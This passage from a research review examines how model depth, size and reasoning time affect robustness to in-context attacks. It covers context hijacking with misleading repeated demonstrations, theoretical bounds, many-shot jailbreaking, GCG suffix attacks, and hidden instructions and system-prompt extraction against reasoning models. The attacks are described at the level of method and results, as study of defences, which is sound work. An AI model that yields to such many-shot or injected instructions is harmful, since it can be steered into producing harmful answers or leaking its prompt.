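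The attacker moves the query just across the boundary between the classes, then fills the prompt with $N$ copies of this new point and its correct label, which is the opposite of the original query's. The label is true but misleading, because it gives the point's side of the boundary but not its distance from it. A learner that minimises squared error treats −1 as the target output at that point, although the true rule gives almost exactly zero there.

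For example, let the true rule and the prior both be $(1, 0)$ and the query $(0.5, 2)$. The starting output is 0.5, so the predicted class is 1. The misleading demonstration is $(0, 2)$ with label −1. Fitting it does not change the first weight, the only one the true rule uses, but it makes the second weight negative, which lowers the output for the query. If a one-layer model takes a gradient step of size 0.025 on the summed error, each copy of the demonstration lowers the output by 0.1, so the sixth copy changes the predicted class.

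Li and colleagues treat the model's $L$ linear layers as $L$ gradient steps, which can begin at any vector. They assume that a well-trained model uses the best starting vector and step size for training prompts with $n$ demonstrations. The best starting vector turns out to be the same at every depth, apart from constants, while the best step size is of order $1/(nL)$, so deeper models take more but smaller steps. In $d$ dimensions, the error rate under attack is then at most about

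$$c_1 - c_2\Big(1 - \frac{Nd}{nL}\Big)^L$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The published bound also has an unspecified constant and logarithmic factors in front of the fraction. If these stay the same at every depth, the term in brackets rises with $L$ and the bound falls.

### How large the effect is

If $Nd/n$ is 0.5 and the unspecified constant is 1, the term is 0.500 for one layer, 0.600 for 12 and 0.604 for 36, and it can never exceed 0.607. Depth therefore helps mainly over the first few layers, but the versions of GPT-2 being compared all have at least 12.

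The proof also gives the model's exact output, which allows a direct comparison with the GPT-2 example. If the prior is neutral about the boundary point, as in the example above, and the starting output is $s$, the number of copies needed to change the answer is about

$$N = \frac{n}{d}\,L\,\Big(1 - (1-s)^{1/L}\Big)$$

In the example, where $s$ is 0.5, a one-layer model changes its answer at the sixth copy, while models with 12 and 36 layers both change theirs at the seventh.

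The table shows how many times more repetitions the deeper models should need than a 12-layer model.

| | 24 layers | 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, starting output 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Theory, starting output 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Theory, upper limit for any starting output | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-2 on Nadal's best sport | 4 | 5.5 |

The GPT-2 figures are above the theory's upper limit. Rounding to whole repetitions can't account for the gap, because the true ratios would still be at least 3.5 and 5.

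Besides being deeper, the 36-layer GPT-2 has about six times as many weights as the 12-layer one, and its token vectors are two thirds longer. It may simply start with a stronger prior that Nadal plays tennis. In the formula, raising the starting output from 0.15 at 12 layers to 0.6 at 36 layers multiplies the number of copies by 5.6, almost entirely because of the stronger prior.

Larger versions may also handle the word "not" better. The theory treats the sentence about Nadal as a correct example with the label "basketball", but it is correct only because of the "not". A model that understands this word has no reason to answer "basketball", but if it overlooks the word, it has in effect received a false example. Jiang and colleagues found that a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions understood such words to some extent. They suggest, without appealing to gradient descent, that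 language models behave like an associative memory, in which words in the prompt retrieve related words whatever the sentence means. Mentioning France, for instance, can push a model towards the wrong answer "French".

The theory's prediction could even be reversed, because the logarithmic factors that the bound leaves open can depend on depth. After training on long prompts, the share of the prior that survives in the final answer is about $(1-\alpha n)^L$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The best share to keep depends mainly on how reliable the demonstrations are, so it should be similar at every depth. If it is 1%, then $\alpha n$ must be 0.99 for one layer, 0.32 for 12 and 0.12 for 36. With $Nd/n$ at 0.5 as before, the term in the bound falls from 0.505 for one layer to 0.125 for 12 and 0.108 for 36. Deeper models are then *easier* to mislead, because a single step responds to a weak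 signal only in proportion to its strength, while a long series of steps eventually fits it.

In experiments, however, depth did help. Li and colleagues trained linear transformers on 20-dimensional inputs and attacked them with more and more copies of the boundary point. Accuracy fell towards 50% at every depth, but it was higher in the deeper models. Small GPT-2-style models that differed only in depth showed the same pattern. This is better evidence about depth than the comparison between pretrained versions of GPT-2, though it comes from a toy task. The experiments also do not test the theorem, which assumes that $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, or about 400 here, because the linear transformers' training prompts had 10 to 40 demonstrations.

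### Attacks that depth or size did not stop

Anwar and colleagues let an attacker alter demonstrations freely and found no consistent gain in robustness as depth increased from 2 to 16 layers. Their models closely resembled the small GPT-2-style models of Li and colleagues, with the same number of attention heads and token vectors of the same length, so their results probably differ because of the task and the attack.

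Li and colleagues attack every model with the same kind of demonstration, while Anwar and colleagues search for the values that work best against each model. A deeper model might handle the fixed attack better and still have weaknesses that a search can find. Li and colleagues' models also have a useful prior to fall back on, which Anwar and colleagues' models lack. The two results are therefore compatible, but only running both attacks on the same models would show whether the search or the missing prior explains why they differ.

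Many-shot jailbreaking is more like context hijacking, since both fill the prompt with examples that contradict the model's starting answer, which the model would do best to keep. Yet Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given chance of a harmful answer. The larger models' power laws also had larger exponents, as they did on many harmless tasks. Similarly, large PaLM models followed flipped labels much more than small ones did.

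The demonstrations in the two attacks differ in how informative they are. Copies of a single boundary point contain almost no information about the query, so a good learner should mostly disregard them. Hundreds of varied exchanges in which an assistant complies are strong evidence about how that assistant behaves, so a better learner will pick up the pattern sooner. Consistent with this explanation, Li and colleagues' deeper linear transformers learned the hidden rule faster and reached higher accuracy when the demonstrations were ordinary.

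Better in-context learning could therefore protect a model from misleading facts but also make it more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking. This explanation reconciles the results, but it is post hoc. Anil and colleagues also compared models by total size, so their study cannot separate the effect of depth from that of width.

### A square-root law for capacity

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, link robustness to the dimension $m$ of each attention head, which they use as a measure of capacity. Their attacker does not alter individual demonstrations. Instead, the attacker shifts the distribution of hidden rules by up to a distance $\rho$, and the model then receives correct demonstrations of a rule from the new distribution. For one layer of linear attention, they bound the worst-case error by

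$$\text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\Big(\frac{1}{N}\Big)$$

They conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so a model needs four times the capacity to withstand twice the shift. They also conclude that the number of extra demonstrations needed to keep the error down grows with $\rho^2$.

The dependence on $m$ has little support in the proof. The proof begins with a lemma that the trained layer performs ridge regression, which a single linear layer cannot do. The ridge regression formula also does not contain $m$, so if the lemma were true, the size of the heads would not affect the model's answers or its robustness. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ enters through a bound on how sensitive the loss is to the hidden rule, but the lemma cited for that bound does not mention $m$. The proof assistant Lean confirmed the key derivations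 of the theorem and its corollaries, but that check did not cover the ridge regression lemma.

Even if the bound is right, it does not support a square-root law for very large models. The $\rho^2$ term does not shrink as $m$ grows, so the shift the bound can guarantee eventually levels off.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, tested the law only on synthetic tasks. In the July revision's synthetic tests, with $m$ between 4 and 1,024, the tolerable shift had a correlation of 0.99 with $\sqrt{m}$ and grew as $m^{0.45}$. Small heads may do badly for a simpler reason: a head with $m$ below $d$ can compare inputs along only $m$ directions. The paper also has a table on a different prediction in which every result is a question mark, although the text below it describes the results as matching the prediction.

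The July revision added a label-flipping test on 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion weights. Zhang, Zhang and Liu call this evidence qualitative. The number of weights was a noisy predictor of robustness, and only models that could learn in context could be robust.

In the theorem, a model is robust if it gives the right answers under an unusual rule that it has to learn from the prompt. "Safer" is a questionable word for this, because a model that quickly adopts whatever pattern its demonstrations follow would score well, and many-shot jailbreaking exploits that ability.

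The paper also suggests that a model's capacity limits how robust fine-tuning can make it. Such a limit may exist, but ordinary models seem to be well short of it, because Anwar and colleagues made their regression models much more robust by adversarial fine-tuning without making them larger.

### Model size and jailbreaks

Recent jailbreak tests show no steady trend with model size. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable model in each of three families was medium-sized, with 14 billion weights in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. Smaller and larger models in the same family resisted jailbreaks better.

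*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. This would suggest that larger models are safer, but with only seven models the correlation was not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on Mistral (7 billion weights), 30.8% on Llama-3.2 (3 billion) and 18.4% on Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Success rates differed much more between Mistral and Llama-3.1, which are almost the same size, than between the two Llama models.

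Results for GCG, the suffix search from earlier sections, seem to conflict. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that GCG's success rate rose from 33% at 1.5 billion weights to 55% at 32 billion. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead measured how much computation an attacker needs, and found that GCG needed 19.8 times as much on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights as on the version with 0.5 billion. JailBroken, an attack that does not use gradients, needed only 2.7 times as much.

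These compute figures are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because running a model with 14 times as many weights takes roughly 14 times as much computation. If the figures include the computation used to run the attacked model, GCG needed only about 1.4 times as much searching on the larger model, and JailBroken needed fewer attempts. Larger models would then take more computation to attack without being much harder to fool.

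Small models sometimes resist an attack because they fail to process it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted a harmful question and a short jailbreak into a model's reasoning while it worked on a harmless question. The smallest model in each family was the most robust and also the most likely to continue with the original question as if nothing had been inserted. This fits the many-shot results, in which larger models responded more strongly to their context.

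These comparisons all use finished models that differ in training as well as size, so they can't isolate the effect of size, let alone depth. They therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorems.

### More reasoning about the same prompt

A model can also do more computation without being larger, by reasoning for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training. In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic and other mathematics problems and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker filled that space with demonstrations that led to a wrong answer, such as 42 for every problem. The attacker's success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although in some settings it rose at first.

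They contrast this with the limited benefit of larger models. One earlier study they cite found that models pretrained with more compute tended to be less robust to jailbreaks. Another, by Howe and colleagues, found that larger models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably.

The gradient-descent theory does not predict the benefit of reasoning. Suppose longer reasoning meant more gradient steps on the same demonstrations. In Li and colleagues' theory, a deeper model is safer only because training gives it a smaller step size, and a model that has finished training can't reduce its step size to make up for extra steps. If a 12-layer model ran its steps twice, the term in the bound would fall from 0.600 to 0.360. With a starting output of 0.5, the output would go from 0.10 to −0.14, and the attack would succeed. The o1 results probably occur instead because reasoning gives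 a model more chance to apply its instruction to ignore the marked text. The regression model can't capture this because it has no instructions.

Reasoning helps less when the rule is unclear. Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers could often reword a request for harmful help until it was debatable whether answering would break the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) similarly found that longer reasoning helped open models against some attacks but not others. When QwQ-32B's reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, its resistance to instructions hidden in the input rose from about 35% to 75%, and its resistance to attempts to extract a secret prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning did not significantly improve the open models' resistance to plainly harmful requests.
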